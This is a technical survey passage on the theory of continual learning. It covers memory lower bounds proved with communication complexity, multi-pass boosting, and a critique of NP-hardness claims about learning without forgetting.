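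- Training on new tasks does not damage what the model learned for old ones.
- Out-of-distribution detection is learnable for each task.
- The tasks do not overlap.
- The model has enough capacity.

The error bound grows with the number of tasks. The theorem assumes no forgetting, which a learner can ensure by giving each task its own parameters. The condition on detecting inputs from outside a task is harder to meet. A task's own data contain no such inputs, so a detector that accepts everything fits the data perfectly. The learner therefore needs stored examples from other tasks or some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

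Kim and colleagues tested their ideas on deep networks by adding out-of-distribution detectors to methods that reserve part of a network for each task. These combinations beat strong existing methods by a wide margin. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* reports good results on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet for ROW, a method that uses a pretrained transformer. Pretrained features probably make unfamiliar classes easier to detect, so ROW's results do not show that a network trained from scratch could meet the same conditions.

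## How much memory does a continual learner need?

Even a learner that reuses features stores at least a few coefficients for each task, and it may also keep a buffer of old examples. Chen and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a learner that sees each task only once and must do well on all of them needs memory that grows with the number of tasks.

### What counts as memory

The learner faces $k$ tasks in sequence. The tasks are realizable, meaning that a single hypothesis from a known class fits all of them perfectly. The class has VC dimension $d$, and each input takes $b$ bits. During a task, the learner can draw unlimited examples and use unlimited working space, but it can carry only $m$ bits to the next task. After the last task, it must use its $m$ bits to produce one function that, with probability at least 99%, has error at most $\epsilon$ on every task.

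The $m$ bits hold the model and any extra information the learner keeps about earlier tasks. A replay buffer therefore uses some of these bits and does not count as a second pass over the old data. The final function may be improper, meaning that it need not belong to the hypothesis class. It receives an input but not the identity of the task, which makes this a form of domain-incremental learning.

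### Storing examples is enough

One solution is to store about $d/\epsilon$ examples from each task, which is enough to learn it, and at the end find a hypothesis that fits all of them. Such a hypothesis exists because the tasks are realizable. The total is about

$$\frac{kdb}{\epsilon}$$

bits, ignoring logarithms. Suppose there are 100 tasks, the error limit is 1%, the class has VC dimension 1,000, and the inputs are images of 784 bytes. The learner then stores 100,000 images per task, or 7.8 GB in total.

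The hypothesis the learner has to find takes much less space to store. The Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that a class of VC dimension $d$ on $2^b$ inputs contains at most about $2^{db}$ hypotheses, so $db$ bits are enough to specify one. In the example, that is 0.8 MB, a ten-thousandth of the space. But the learner can't determine which hypothesis to store until it has seen the last task.

Some classes need far less memory than this. For thresholds on a line, the learner can store only the smallest example labelled 1 across all tasks and use it as the threshold. This takes $b$ bits regardless of the number of tasks or the error limit, so a lower bound of order $kdb/\epsilon$ cannot hold for every class.

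Chen and colleagues proved that for any $k$ and $d$, any $\epsilon$ up to 0.01, and any $b$ above a constant times $\log(kd/\epsilon)$, there is a class of VC dimension at most $2d$ for which every learner needs memory of order $kdb/\epsilon$ to handle $k+1$ tasks. Even an improper learner can do little better on such a class than store the examples. Chen and colleagues report that Knoblauch and colleagues had earlier shown only a bound of order $db$, and only for proper learners.

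### Why the proof needs three people

The proof uses communication complexity, which counts the bits that people must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input. If Alice holds the early tasks and Bob holds the last one, Alice can run the learner on her tasks and send its memory to Bob, who continues the run on his. So if they can't solve the problem with a short message from Alice, no learner with a small memory can solve it.

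With only Alice and Bob, however, a short message is enough. Alice sends one hypothesis that fits all her tasks, which takes about $db$ bits. Bob then defines a function that uses his own labels for the inputs in his task and Alice's hypothesis for all other inputs. This function makes no errors on any task.

A real learner could not always do the same, because Bob's function may take a huge number of bits to write down. Chen and colleagues therefore add a third person, Charlie. Bob sends him a message, which is the learner's memory after the last task. Charlie also receives a test input and must return the correct label. Alice's message to Bob and Bob's message to Charlie are now each limited to $m$ bits.

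#### The simple version

In the simplest hard class, the inputs are divided into $k$ blocks of $d$ cells, with $B=kd$ items in each cell. Each hypothesis has one special block. It assigns the label 1 to one item in each cell of that block, 0 to the block's other items, and 1 to every item outside the block. The VC dimension is about $d$, because no hypothesis assigns the label 0 to items in two different blocks.

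Each of Alice's $k$ tasks covers one block and contains one item from each cell in that block, all labeled 1. Bob's task covers a single block and contains half of the items in each of its cells, never including Alice's, all labeled 0. The table shows a small case with three blocks, one cell per block and eight items per cell.

| Block | Alice's item, label 1 | Bob's items, label 0 |
|---|---|---|
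| 1 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 5 | none |

After Alice's tasks, exactly three hypotheses remain, one for each choice of special block. Bob's task shows that block 2 is special. Charlie then receives an item from block 2, which is equally likely to be Alice's item or one of Bob's, and must give its label.

The question is easy if the learner has kept item 6 in memory. Otherwise, Bob can still help Charlie by describing his own items, but describing half of the $B$ items in a cell takes on the order of $B = kd$ bits.

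Alice could instead send information about her items. She does not know which block Bob holds or which cell Charlie will ask about, so she has to cover all $kd$ items. Because the items are independent, a message of $m$ bits carries at most $m/(kd)$ bits of information about each one on average. With 100 blocks of 10 cells, a 100-bit message gives at most a tenth of a bit per item on average, which is almost useless to Charlie. So either Alice's message or Bob's must have on the order of $kd$ bits.

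To bring in the factor $1/\epsilon$, Chen and colleagues let each of Alice's tasks cover $1/(100\epsilon)$ blocks. At $\epsilon=0.001$ this is 10 blocks, each with a tenth of the task's probability. Even if all the permitted 0.1% error falls in one block, the learner can be wrong on only 1% of that block's probability. It must therefore remember every block, and there are now $k/(100\epsilon)$ of them.

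#### Lines instead of items

This argument shows that the learner needs about one bit per item, but the full bound is about $b$ bits per item. Adding more items to each cell would not prove the full bound, because Alice could divide a cell's items at random into 100 groups and use 7 bits to say which group contains hers. Charlie would answer 1 if his item is in that group and 0 otherwise. He would always be right about Alice's item and wrong about only 1% of Bob's, however many items the cell has.

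Chen and colleagues get around this by replacing items with lines. Each cell becomes a grid of $p\times p$ points, where $p$ is a prime number, and Alice's item becomes the set of points $(x,y)$ that satisfy

$$ax+y\equiv c \pmod p$$

for some $a$ and $c$. For $p=5$, the line $x+y\equiv3$ contains the points $(0,3)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,0)$ and $(4,4)$. There are $p^2$ such lines, each with $p$ points, and $p$ of them pass through each point. Bob now has a set of $0.2p$ lines that includes Alice's, but he does not know which one is hers. His task gives the label 0 to every point that is on none of these lines, which is at least 80% of the grid.

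A rough hint about the line no longer helps Charlie, because he sees only a single point. If $p$ is about 10,000, there are about 100 million lines. A 7-bit hint that rules out 99% of them leaves a million, and about 100 of these pass through any given point, so any point could still be on Alice's line. To exclude much of the grid, Charlie needs to narrow the choice to about $p$ lines, which takes $\log_2 p$ bits. That is about 13 bits here, half the number needed to identify the line exactly.

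The proof makes this precise using the set of points that Charlie labels 1. Suppose at least $p$ lines have 90% or more of their points in this set. Two lines share at most one point, so together these lines put more than 40% of the grid in the set. The correct label is 0 on at least 80% of the grid, so Charlie wrongly answers 1 on at least a fifth of it. Since half of his test points are Bob's, he is wrong at least 10% of the time. Now suppose fewer than $p$ lines have 90% or more of their points in the set. Alice's line is unlikely to be one of them unless Charlie has about $\log_2 p$ bits of information about it. If her line isn't one of them, he is wrong on more than 10% of its points.

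Bob cannot make up for a short message from Alice. He has a list of candidate lines, but a message of fewer than $\sqrt p$ bits gives Charlie almost no information about any one of them. A cell has $p^2$ points, so $p$ grows exponentially with the input length $b$, and the condition on $b$ ensures that $\sqrt p$ is larger than $kdb/\epsilon$. It therefore takes fewer bits for Alice to send on the order of $b$ bits about each of the roughly $kd/\epsilon$ lines.

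### Going through the tasks again

In this construction, the learner needs so much memory only because it finds out too late which block matters. On a second pass through the tasks, it could keep only the $d$ lines in that block, which takes about $db$ bits. The same would be true in a single pass if Bob's task came first.

Chen and colleagues show that repeated passes help for every class, not only for this one. Their algorithm is a form of boosting, which combines several imperfect hypotheses into an accurate one. It uses multiplicative weights, so each mistake on an example multiplies that example's weight by a fixed factor. With $c$ passes, the algorithm works as follows:

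1. During each pass, the learner collects a training set of about $d/\alpha$ examples from all the tasks, where $\alpha$ is a small number that depends on $c$. It favours examples with large weights.
2. At the end of the pass, it finds a hypothesis that fits the training set. This hypothesis misclassifies at most a share $\alpha$ of the total weight. The learner stores it and discards the training set.
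3. In the next pass, every example that the new hypothesis gets wrong has its weight multiplied by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.
4. After the last pass, the learner labels each input by a majority vote of its $c$ hypotheses.

An example's weight depends only on how many of the earlier hypotheses misclassify it, so the learner never stores the weights. Whenever it draws an example, it computes the weight and accepts the example with probability proportional to it. As each new task arrives, the learner replaces some of the examples it holds to mix the tasks in the right proportions.

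#### Why the vote is accurate

At the start of a pass, suppose the total weight is 1. The new hypothesis misclassifies a share of at most $\alpha$. Multiplying that share by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ raises it to at most $1-\alpha$, and the rest of the weight does not change. The total is therefore at most $2(1-\alpha)$ after one pass and $[2(1-\alpha)]^c$ after $c$ passes. An example that the majority vote gets wrong has fooled at least $c/2$ hypotheses, so its weight has grown by at least $((1-\alpha)/\alpha)^{c/2}$. Dividing the first quantity by the second bounds the share of such examples:

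$$\big(2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\big)^c .$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\tfrac14(2k/\epsilon)^{-2/c}$, which makes this error, averaged over all $k$ tasks, at most $\epsilon/2k$. Even if every mistake falls in one task, the error on that task is therefore at most $\epsilon/2$.

Some examples could become so heavy that drawing them in the right proportion would take a huge number of samples. The algorithm therefore uses the other half of the permitted error to ignore a small fraction of each task's heaviest examples in each pass, and it caps the weights of the rest. It then needs about $(k/\epsilon)^{4/c}(k+d)/\epsilon$ samples in total, up to factors polynomial in $c$ and in logarithms.

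#### How much memory the passes save

With fewer passes, each hypothesis has to be more accurate, so the training set has to be larger. The set contains about $d/\alpha$ examples of $b$ bits, which gives a memory of about

$$\Big(\frac k\epsilon\Big)^{2/c}db$$

bits. The table applies this to the example with 100 tasks and an error limit of 1%, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Passes | Error allowed for each hypothesis | Memory, as a multiple of $db$ | Memory for the images |
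|---|---|---|---|
| 1, storing examples | – | 10,000 | 7.8 GB |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10,000 | 7.8 GB |
| 4 | 0.18% | 100 | 78 MB |
| 8 | 2.1% | 10 | 7.8 MB |
| 16 | 7.2% | 3.2 | 2.5 MB |

By this formula, two passes save no memory, while four reduce it a hundredfold. Further passes save less and less. The learner must also store its $c$ hypotheses, which take about $c\,db$ bits. At 16 passes, the hypotheses take more space than the training set in the table.

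Earlier algorithms for learning several tasks together put a weight on each task as a whole, and would need about $db/\epsilon+k$ bits if run over about $\log k$ passes. Weighting single examples removes the factor $1/\epsilon$.

On each pass in this model, the learner returns to the original tasks and can draw unlimited fresh examples from each. That may be realistic for a robot that keeps returning to the same places, but it does not describe a learner that replays a small buffer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could inspire new replay methods, but they did no experiments.

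### Proper learners

The algorithm is improper, because a majority vote of hypotheses need not belong to the class. A vote of three linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. In a single pass, allowing hypotheses outside the class saves little memory in the worst case. A proper learner can store the examples and choose a hypothesis from the class, and its memory use matches the lower bound for improper learners up to logarithmic factors.

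Over several passes, the difference can be very large. Chen and colleagues construct another class for which every proper learner needs at least about

$$\frac{kdb}{c^3\epsilon}$$

bits, ignoring logarithms. An improper learner has the number of passes in the exponent, whereas a proper learner can save at most a factor of about $c^3$. To bring the memory down to about $db$, an improper learner needs a number of passes of order $\log(k/\epsilon)$, and a proper one needs at least about $(k/\epsilon)^{1/3}$. This is the exponential gap between them.

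The gap appears only when $k/\epsilon$ is large. With 100 tasks, an error limit of 1% and eight passes, the improper algorithm's memory is $10db$ and the lower bound for proper learners is $20db$. These figures leave out constants, so the difference between them is not meaningful. With a million tasks, they become $100db$ and $195{,}000db$.

#### Following a chain of pointers

The proof relies on a problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each have a table that maps every number from 1 to $n$ to a number in the same range. They look up 1 in Alice's table, look up the result in Bob's, return to Alice's, and so on. If Alice's table maps 1 to 7, Bob's maps 7 to 4 and Alice's maps 4 to 2, the chain runs 1, 7, 4, 2. They can follow the chain easily by taking turns sending each other the latest number. If they have too few turns, they must exchange a large part of their tables, because neither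 knows in advance which entries the chain will reach.

Alice's table becomes the first half of the tasks and Bob's the second half. One pass covers both halves, so it allows two steps along the chain. The class requires $2c+1$ steps, one more than $c$ passes allow. A hypothesis in this class specifies the chain, so a proper learner must follow the chain to produce a good one. Chen and colleagues also encode the table entries with an error-correcting code, so a hypothesis with even one wrong entry in a block that the chain visits misclassifies at least half of the examples there. A small error on the task therefore guarantees that the entries in those blocks are right.

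Every example in these tasks has the label 1, so an improper learner could answer 1 to every input and be right without using any memory. A proper learner cannot do this, because every hypothesis in the class labels some inputs 0. The lower bound therefore comes from requiring the learner to choose a hypothesis from the class. It has little bearing on neural networks, which Chen and colleagues regard as improper learners.

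#### When the learner cannot revise an old output layer

Peng and Risteski (2022) found in *Continual learning* that a restriction on the learner can make the problem impossible even with unlimited samples. Their learner uses one feature map for all tasks and a separate linear output layer for each task. It may keep changing the feature map within a given class, but it must freeze each output layer when that task ends.

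In their example, the input is $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ and the two features are

$$(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)^2\quad\text{and}\quad(w_1x_2+w_2x_3)^2 .$$

The first task is to compute $x_2^2$. The learner can set $w=(0,1)$ and use the first feature, or set $w=(1,0)$ and use the second. The next task is equally likely to be $x_3^2$, which requires $w=(0,1)$, or $x_1^2$, which requires $w=(1,0)$. If the frozen output layer uses the wrong feature, the learner can do well on one task but not on both. Peng and Risteski prove that no learner of this kind can guarantee an error below 1/1000 on both tasks with probability at least 1/2.

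As in the argument with Alice and Bob, the learner must decide what to keep before it knows what the next task will need. Here, though, the obstacle is the frozen output layer rather than a lack of memory. If the learner could swap the two entries of that layer, it would solve both tasks without any old data. Freezing old output layers is common in practice because it seems safe, but it is only safe if the features beneath them continue to represent the same things.

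### What the bound means for neural networks

Chen and colleagues write that their result suggests "one essentially needs a new device for each task". This is a fair description of the hard class but not of learning in general, as the example of thresholds shows. The theorem does show that no method with a fixed memory can guarantee a low error on every task for every class of a given VC dimension and every realizable sequence. This applies to regularisation, projection and replay, so a guarantee for any of them has to rest on a further assumption.

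The bound does not settle whether a particular network needs memory that grows with the number of tasks. The bound also applies to a network large enough to compute every function in the hard class, but such a network probably has a much larger VC dimension than the class, and its weights may already hold more than the required number of bits. Chen and colleagues build a different class for each $k$ and $\epsilon$, with labels that depend on lines in modular arithmetic, and nothing suggests that photographs or sentences have this structure.

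The bound also shows how memory must grow, but not how many bytes a learner needs. With the constants from the proof included, the guaranteed minimum is about 2.4 million times smaller than $kdb/\epsilon$, so if the formula gives 7.8 GB, the guaranteed minimum is about 3 KB. This guarantee applies only to inputs much longer than the small images in the example. The true requirement for the hard class may be much closer to 7.8 GB, but the theorem does not prove this.

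#### Every task or the average task

The factor of $k$ comes from requiring a low error on every task. If an average error of $\epsilon$ is acceptable, the learner can store about $d/\epsilon$ examples in total, chosen at random from all the tasks, and fit those. This takes about $db/\epsilon$ bits, or 78 MB for the images, however many tasks there are.

The hard sequence is almost trivial under this weaker requirement. After Bob's task, the learner can answer 0 everywhere in his block and 1 everywhere else. With 100 early tasks and $\epsilon=0.01$, each early task covers one block. The learner is therefore completely wrong on only one of them, and its average error is just under 1%.

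*Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) gives a positive result of this kind for replay. It assumes that all the tasks share one predictor and that the buffer holds roughly the same number of examples from each task, which random sampling achieves. The bound on the average error tightens as more tasks arrive.

A learner that knew the task's identity at test time could also solve the hard sequence trivially, by answering 0 on the last task and 1 on all the others. More generally, such a learner can store one hypothesis per task, which takes about $kdb$ bits. This memory still grows with the number of tasks but not with $1/\epsilon$.

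#### Why other results do not conflict with the bound

Roughly speaking, a learner must remember which hypotheses are still possible. For thresholds, these hypotheses form an interval, which two numbers describe. In the hard class, $k/(100\epsilon)$ separate hypotheses remain after the early tasks. They share no structure that would allow a shorter description, so the learner has to store each one individually.

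Exact least squares, like learning thresholds, requires little memory. Each task has a flat set of solutions, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) explains that a solution to all the tasks lies where these sets intersect. The learner can store just this intersection, which has a short description however many tasks there are.

Shared features reduce memory in a similar way. Peng and Risteski count $kr+dr$ numbers for $k$ tasks that share $r$ linear features of $d$ inputs each, compared with $kd$ for separate weight vectors. The total still grows with $k$, though only by $r$ numbers per task, and the learner has to know which task it faces.

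Their algorithm, DPGrad, uses only this much memory and does not forget. Task $i$ uses the weight vector $Uv_i$, where $U$ holds the shared features and $v_i$ is the task's own output layer. DPGrad changes $U$ only in ways that leave $Uv_j$ the same for every earlier task $j$, and it makes new features perpendicular to the old ones. The guarantee assumes that labels are noise-free and that each new task adds either no new direction or a clearly visible one.

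The bounded buffer of Wang and colleagues is also consistent with the lower bound. The buffer does not include the predictors that their learner outputs after each task, and their guarantee doesn't require one final function that works on every task.

### Related memory bounds

Later research has mostly extended the question to other settings. One line of work shows that large memory requirements also arise in natural problems. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, studied a learner with a single task, limited data and one pass over its examples. Their problems include sparse linear classifiers, which use only a few of the inputs. If an example takes $b$ bits, the best hypothesis takes $\kappa$ bits and the learner sees $N$ examples, it needs about $b\kappa\cdot\kappa/N$ bits of memory. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower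 Bounds for Learning Problems*, proved that with $L$ passes the requirement is still at least about

$$b\kappa\cdot\frac{\kappa}{NL} .$$

If $b$, $\kappa$ and $N$ are all 1,000, a learner that makes one pass needs about a million bits, which is enough to store every example. The bound drops to 100,000 bits with ten passes or with ten times as much data. Extra data can substitute for memory in this setting because a learner with plenty of examples can discard most of them. In continual learning, no amount of data within a task reduces the memory needed, because the learner cannot yet tell which information in it will matter.

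Continual learning also differs from online decision-making in that the learner has to remember old tasks, because it can be tested on anything it has seen. An online learner repeatedly chooses an action, then sees how well each option did, and has to do well on what comes next. *Learning through the lens of computation* (Peng, 2024) compares the two. If the environment doesn't react to an online learner's choices, a memory that grows only with a power of a logarithm is enough for near-optimal decisions. If it does react, the learner can save at most a quadratic factor in memory. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) also uses an argument with Alice, Bob and Charlie for its memory bounds.

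Between storing nothing and storing everything, a learner can use more memory to gain accuracy. Li, Wu and Braverman study this trade-off for two linear regression tasks in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*. Their learner uses a regularisation penalty, and its memory is the number of vectors needed to define that penalty. Using more vectors lowers its error over the two tasks. The trade-off is gradual, whereas the theorem of Chen and colleagues covers only success or failure at a fixed error limit. Li, Wu and Braverman's result is limited to two tasks, so it does not show how many vectors a long sequence would need.

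## Is learning without forgetting computationally intractable?

The memory bounds of Chen and colleagues hold even for a learner with unlimited computing time. Knoblauch and colleagues ask how much computation a learner needs to stay good at every task, and conclude that the problem is NP-hard. If they are right, every efficient learner will forget on some sequence of tasks, however much it stores, unless P = NP.

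### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is true, or $c$ is false", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Checking an assignment is quick, but 100 variables have about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

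NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as 3-SAT, is called NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

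Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, showing that a fast method for it would also solve a known hard problem quickly. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so typical inputs may still be easy.

### Finding a point that every task accepts

Knoblauch and colleagues describe each task by the set of parameters that pass some criterion on it:

$$S_t=\{\theta:\ \theta\text{ passes on task }t\}.$$

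A learner is optimal if, after every task $t$, its parameters lie in the intersection $S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_t$, where $S_i$ is the set of parameters that pass on task $i$. The definition also requires the learner to treat two tasks identically if the same parameters pass on both. The analysis therefore needs only the sets, not the data.

To decide whether two sets $A$ and $B$ intersect, we can construct two tasks, one passed by exactly the parameters in $A$ and the other by exactly those in $B$, run an optimal learner on them, and check whether its final parameters lie in both sets. Running an optimal learner must therefore be at least as hard as deciding whether $A$ and $B$ intersect.

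The published definition requires success on every sequence of allowed tasks, which is impossible if two allowed tasks have no common solution. This is easy to fix by requiring success only when a common solution exists. The reduction still works, because if the learner's final parameters fail on either task, no common solution exists.

According to the main theorem, optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the possible solution sets include all polytopes or all tropical hypersurfaces. A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, such as a cube. The paper's examples do not use tropical hypersurfaces.

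### Polytopes are the easy case

Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a linear model that passes on a task if its error is at most $\epsilon$ on every example:

$$-\epsilon\le y_i-\theta\cdot x_i\le\epsilon .$$

Each example contributes two linear inequalities, so the parameters that pass form a polytope if there are enough examples to bound the region. The paper concludes that continual learning is NP-hard even for this simple model.

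When linear inequalities define the polytopes, the combined list of inequalities defines their intersection, as Fukuda (2004) notes in *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the intersection*. Finding a point that satisfies the combined list is a linear program, and Khachiyan published a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979. For 100 tasks with 1,000 examples each and two inequalities per example, the learner has to satisfy 200,000 inequalities, which takes polynomial time.

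The paper's second example limits the average absolute error on a task instead of the error on each example. This is also a linear program. It needs one extra variable $s_i$ per example, with

$$s_i\ge y_i-\theta\cdot x_i,\qquad s_i\ge\theta\cdot x_i-y_i,\qquad \sum_i s_i\le n\epsilon .$$

Knoblauch and colleagues cite Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* (2008) for the hardness of intersecting polytopes, but that paper proves something different. Tiwary shows that deciding whether the intersection of two polytopes differs from a third polytope is NP-complete if, for example, all three are given as lists of corners. The difficulty is in describing the whole intersection, which can have an enormous number of corners. For example, a cube in 100 dimensions has 200 faces but about $10^{30}$ corners.

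A learner needs only one point in the intersection, not a full description of it. Finding one is easy even if the polytopes are given by their corners $v_i$ and $u_j$. A linear program can be used to find non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, each set adding up to 1, such that $\sum_i\lambda_iv_i=\sum_j\mu_ju_j$. The polytope half of the theorem therefore does not follow from the cited result, and a learner that keeps all the inequalities can solve the paper's linear examples in polynomial time.

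There does not seem to be a published correction. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) repeats the NP-hardness result as proved, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* repeats the claim about polytopes.

### What survives of the theorem

A tropical polynomial is the minimum of several linear functions, and its hypersurface is the set of points where at least two of them tie for the minimum. For example, the hypersurface of $\min(2x,\,x,\,1)$ consists of the two points $x=0$ and $x=1$. Unlike a polytope, such a set can have gaps, so it can encode a choice between separate options.

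Theobald's *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* proves that deciding whether tropical hypersurfaces share a point is NP-complete if their number can grow with the input. The proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem. Some hypersurfaces restrict every variable to 0 or 1, and others represent the clauses, so a common point corresponds to an assignment that satisfies every clause.

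For any fixed number of hypersurfaces, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. An algorithm can try every combination of which two linear functions tie in each polynomial, and check each combination with a linear program. With ten linear functions per polynomial, each polynomial has 45 possible pairs. Two hypersurfaces need at most $45^2=2{,}025$ linear programs, but 100 hypersurfaces could need $45^{100}$, or about $10^{165}$.

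| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do several polytopes share a point? | polynomial time |
| Does the intersection of two polytopes differ from a proposed one, if all are given by corners? | NP-complete |
| Do two tropical hypersurfaces share a point? | polynomial time |
| Does an arbitrary number of tropical hypersurfaces share a point? | NP-complete |

The tropical half of the theorem therefore holds for long sequences of tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues don't give a learning problem with tropical hypersurfaces as its solution sets, but the idea behind Theobald's proof also works with ordinary multiplication. Suppose a model's output is a product of three factors, where the input selects the factors and each is either $\theta_i$ or $1-\theta_i$. One task has a single example with the label 0 and the output

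$$(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)\,\theta_3 .$$

The model fits this example if $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=1$ or $\theta_3=0$, which corresponds to the clause "$a$ is true, or $b$ is true, or $c$ is false". Any single task of this kind is easy, since changing one parameter solves it. But finding parameters that fit all the tasks means solving a 3-SAT problem, so continual learning without forgetting is NP-hard for this model.

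### Joint training is just as hard

This hardness does not depend on the order of the tasks. A learner that trained on all the clauses at once would have to find the same parameters. More generally, a learner that keeps all its data can solve the joint problem afresh after each task, so $T$ tasks take at most $T$ times the computation of the largest joint problem. Conversely, the final parameters of an optimal continual learner solve the joint problem. With unlimited memory, continual learning and joint learning are therefore equally hard up to a factor of $T$.

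Learning even a single task can be intractable. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Knoblauch and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the learner receives each task's full solution set directly.

They suggest that NP-hardness explains why reliable continual learning has been so difficult to achieve. But joint training usually works well on the benchmarks where sequential training fails, such as class-incremental Split MNIST. Gradient descent easily finds good parameters for all the tasks when it has all the data. In such cases, sequential training fails because it loses access to old data, not because the computation is hard.

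### Perfect memory

The second result of Knoblauch and colleagues is that an optimal learner needs perfect memory. They group parameter settings that pass exactly the same possible tasks, since a learner loses nothing by keeping only one setting from each group. (Their formal definition also allows settings that pass additional tasks, so the groups can overlap, which contradicts one of the paper's lemmas.) A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct, from what it has stored, at least one setting from every group that passes all the tasks so far.

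The proof requires each group to be the only one that passes some possible task or short sequence of tasks. If the learner no longer stores whether a particular group passed the earlier tasks, and only that group passes the next one, the learner cannot determine whether a common solution remains.

This argument works if the learner has to detect conflicts between tasks, but fails if the learner only has to find a common solution when one exists. When only one group passes the new task, such a learner can choose that group without remembering the earlier tasks, because that group must be the common solution if there is one.

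A learner needs memory when more than one setting passes the new task. Suppose only setting $a$ passes the first task, while $a$ and $b$ both pass the second. The learner must choose $a$, but it can't tell this from the second task alone. Chen and colleagues use this kind of uncertainty to prove a bound on memory in bits. Their proof assumes from the start that a common solution exists, so it is the sounder argument for large memory requirements.

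Perfect memory, by definition, requires only enough information to recover the remaining solutions, which sometimes have a short description. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* interprets perfect memory more strictly, as saving all the data seen so far.

### The Ideal Continual Learner

*The Ideal Continual Learner* turns the same intersections into a learning procedure. The learner starts with the set $K_0$ of all parameters, and after each task it keeps those members of the current set with the lowest loss on the new task:

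$$K_t=\operatorname*{argmin}_{w\in K_{t-1}}L_t(w).$$

The central assumption is that some parameters minimise the loss on every task at once. $K_t$ is then the intersection of the tasks' solution sets, so the learner never forgets. $K_t$ is also the set of solutions that joint training would find, whatever positive weights it gives to the tasks, because the weighted sum of losses is minimised only where every loss is at its minimum.

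For linear regression, the learner can store $K_t$ as one solution $\hat w$ and a matrix $K$ whose columns span the directions that leave all old outputs unchanged. Every remaining solution has the form $\hat w+Ka$, so the next task is an ordinary regression for the coefficients $a$. In the two-vector example at 60°, task A fixes the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free. Task B has features $(0.5,0.866)$ and label $-1$, so the learner solves $0.5+0.866a=-1$ for the second weight, $a$. This gives $(1,-1.73)$, the same weights that orthogonal gradient descent and joint training find.

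The agreement with orthogonal gradient descent is no coincidence. If $h$ is the gradient of the new task's loss and $\gamma$ is the step size, the projected update in linear regression is

$$w\leftarrow w-\gamma KK^\top h .$$

This is the same as ordinary gradient descent on the coefficients $a$. Several projection methods for deep networks apply this update separately to each layer and differ mainly in how they approximate and store $KK^\top$.

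In a second example, matrix factorisation, the learner represents each task's data as combinations of a few basis vectors. It adds new basis vectors only for the part of the new data that the old ones cannot represent. This resembles methods that enlarge a network for each task, but here the data determine exactly how much to add, and the learner does not need to be told which task it is doing at test time.

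#### When the procedure is tractable

Assuming a shared solution is not enough by itself to avoid NP-hardness, although *The Ideal Continual Learner* says that the assumption "sidesteps" it. In the model with products of three factors, knowing that the clauses have a solution would not reveal what it is. If an efficient algorithm could find a solution to 3-SAT whenever one existed, we could also use it to determine whether any instance has a solution, by running it for its maximum time and checking whether its answer works.

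The two examples are tractable because of their structure. In linear regression, for instance, each task's solution set is flat, and so is any intersection of these sets. The solution set of a deep network has no known short description, and the paper calls its learner "ideal" because nobody can yet implement it exactly for such networks.

#### Replay as an approximation

Replay avoids describing the solution set by keeping a sample of the data that define it. *The Ideal Continual Learner* analyses a learner that minimises its average loss on the current task plus its average loss on $s$ stored examples from each old task. If some parameters minimise the expected loss on every task, the total expected loss over all tasks exceeds its lowest possible value by at most a sum of error terms, one per task. For a model with $n$ parameters, each old task's term shrinks roughly like

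$$\sqrt{\frac ns},$$

ignoring logarithms and constants. The bound depends on how many examples the learner stores, but not on which ones, as long as it chooses them at random. All of the permitted error could fall on a single task.

The bound is uninformative for small buffers. A network with 89,610 parameters, like the one in Bennani and colleagues' MNIST experiments, would need well over 89,610 stored examples per task to get a useful guarantee. A learner that instead requires every old task's loss to stay near its minimum gets a separate guarantee for each task, but must solve a harder constrained problem.

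#### Stuck in the past

The procedure can fail badly if no shared solution exists. Suppose the second task has the same input as the first but the opposite label, $-1$ instead of 1. The learner has already restricted itself to weights that output 1, all of which do equally badly on the new task, so it will keep outputting 1 however many examples of the new label it sees. Joint training on equal amounts of data from both tasks would settle on 0. *The Ideal Continual Learner* describes this failure as being "obsessed with the past" and points out that projection methods share it.

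If the label changed because the world changed, even the compromise of 0 is wrong, and the learner should output $-1$ and forget the old task.

### Should a learner remember every task?

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a goal that allows such forgetting. At each step, the learner takes an action and receives a reward $R$. For a classifier, the reward could be 1 for a correct prediction on the next example and 0 for a mistake. The goal is to maximise the long-run average

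$$\bar r=\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]$$

with a limited amount of computation per step. (The lower limit, lim inf, covers averages that never settle down.)

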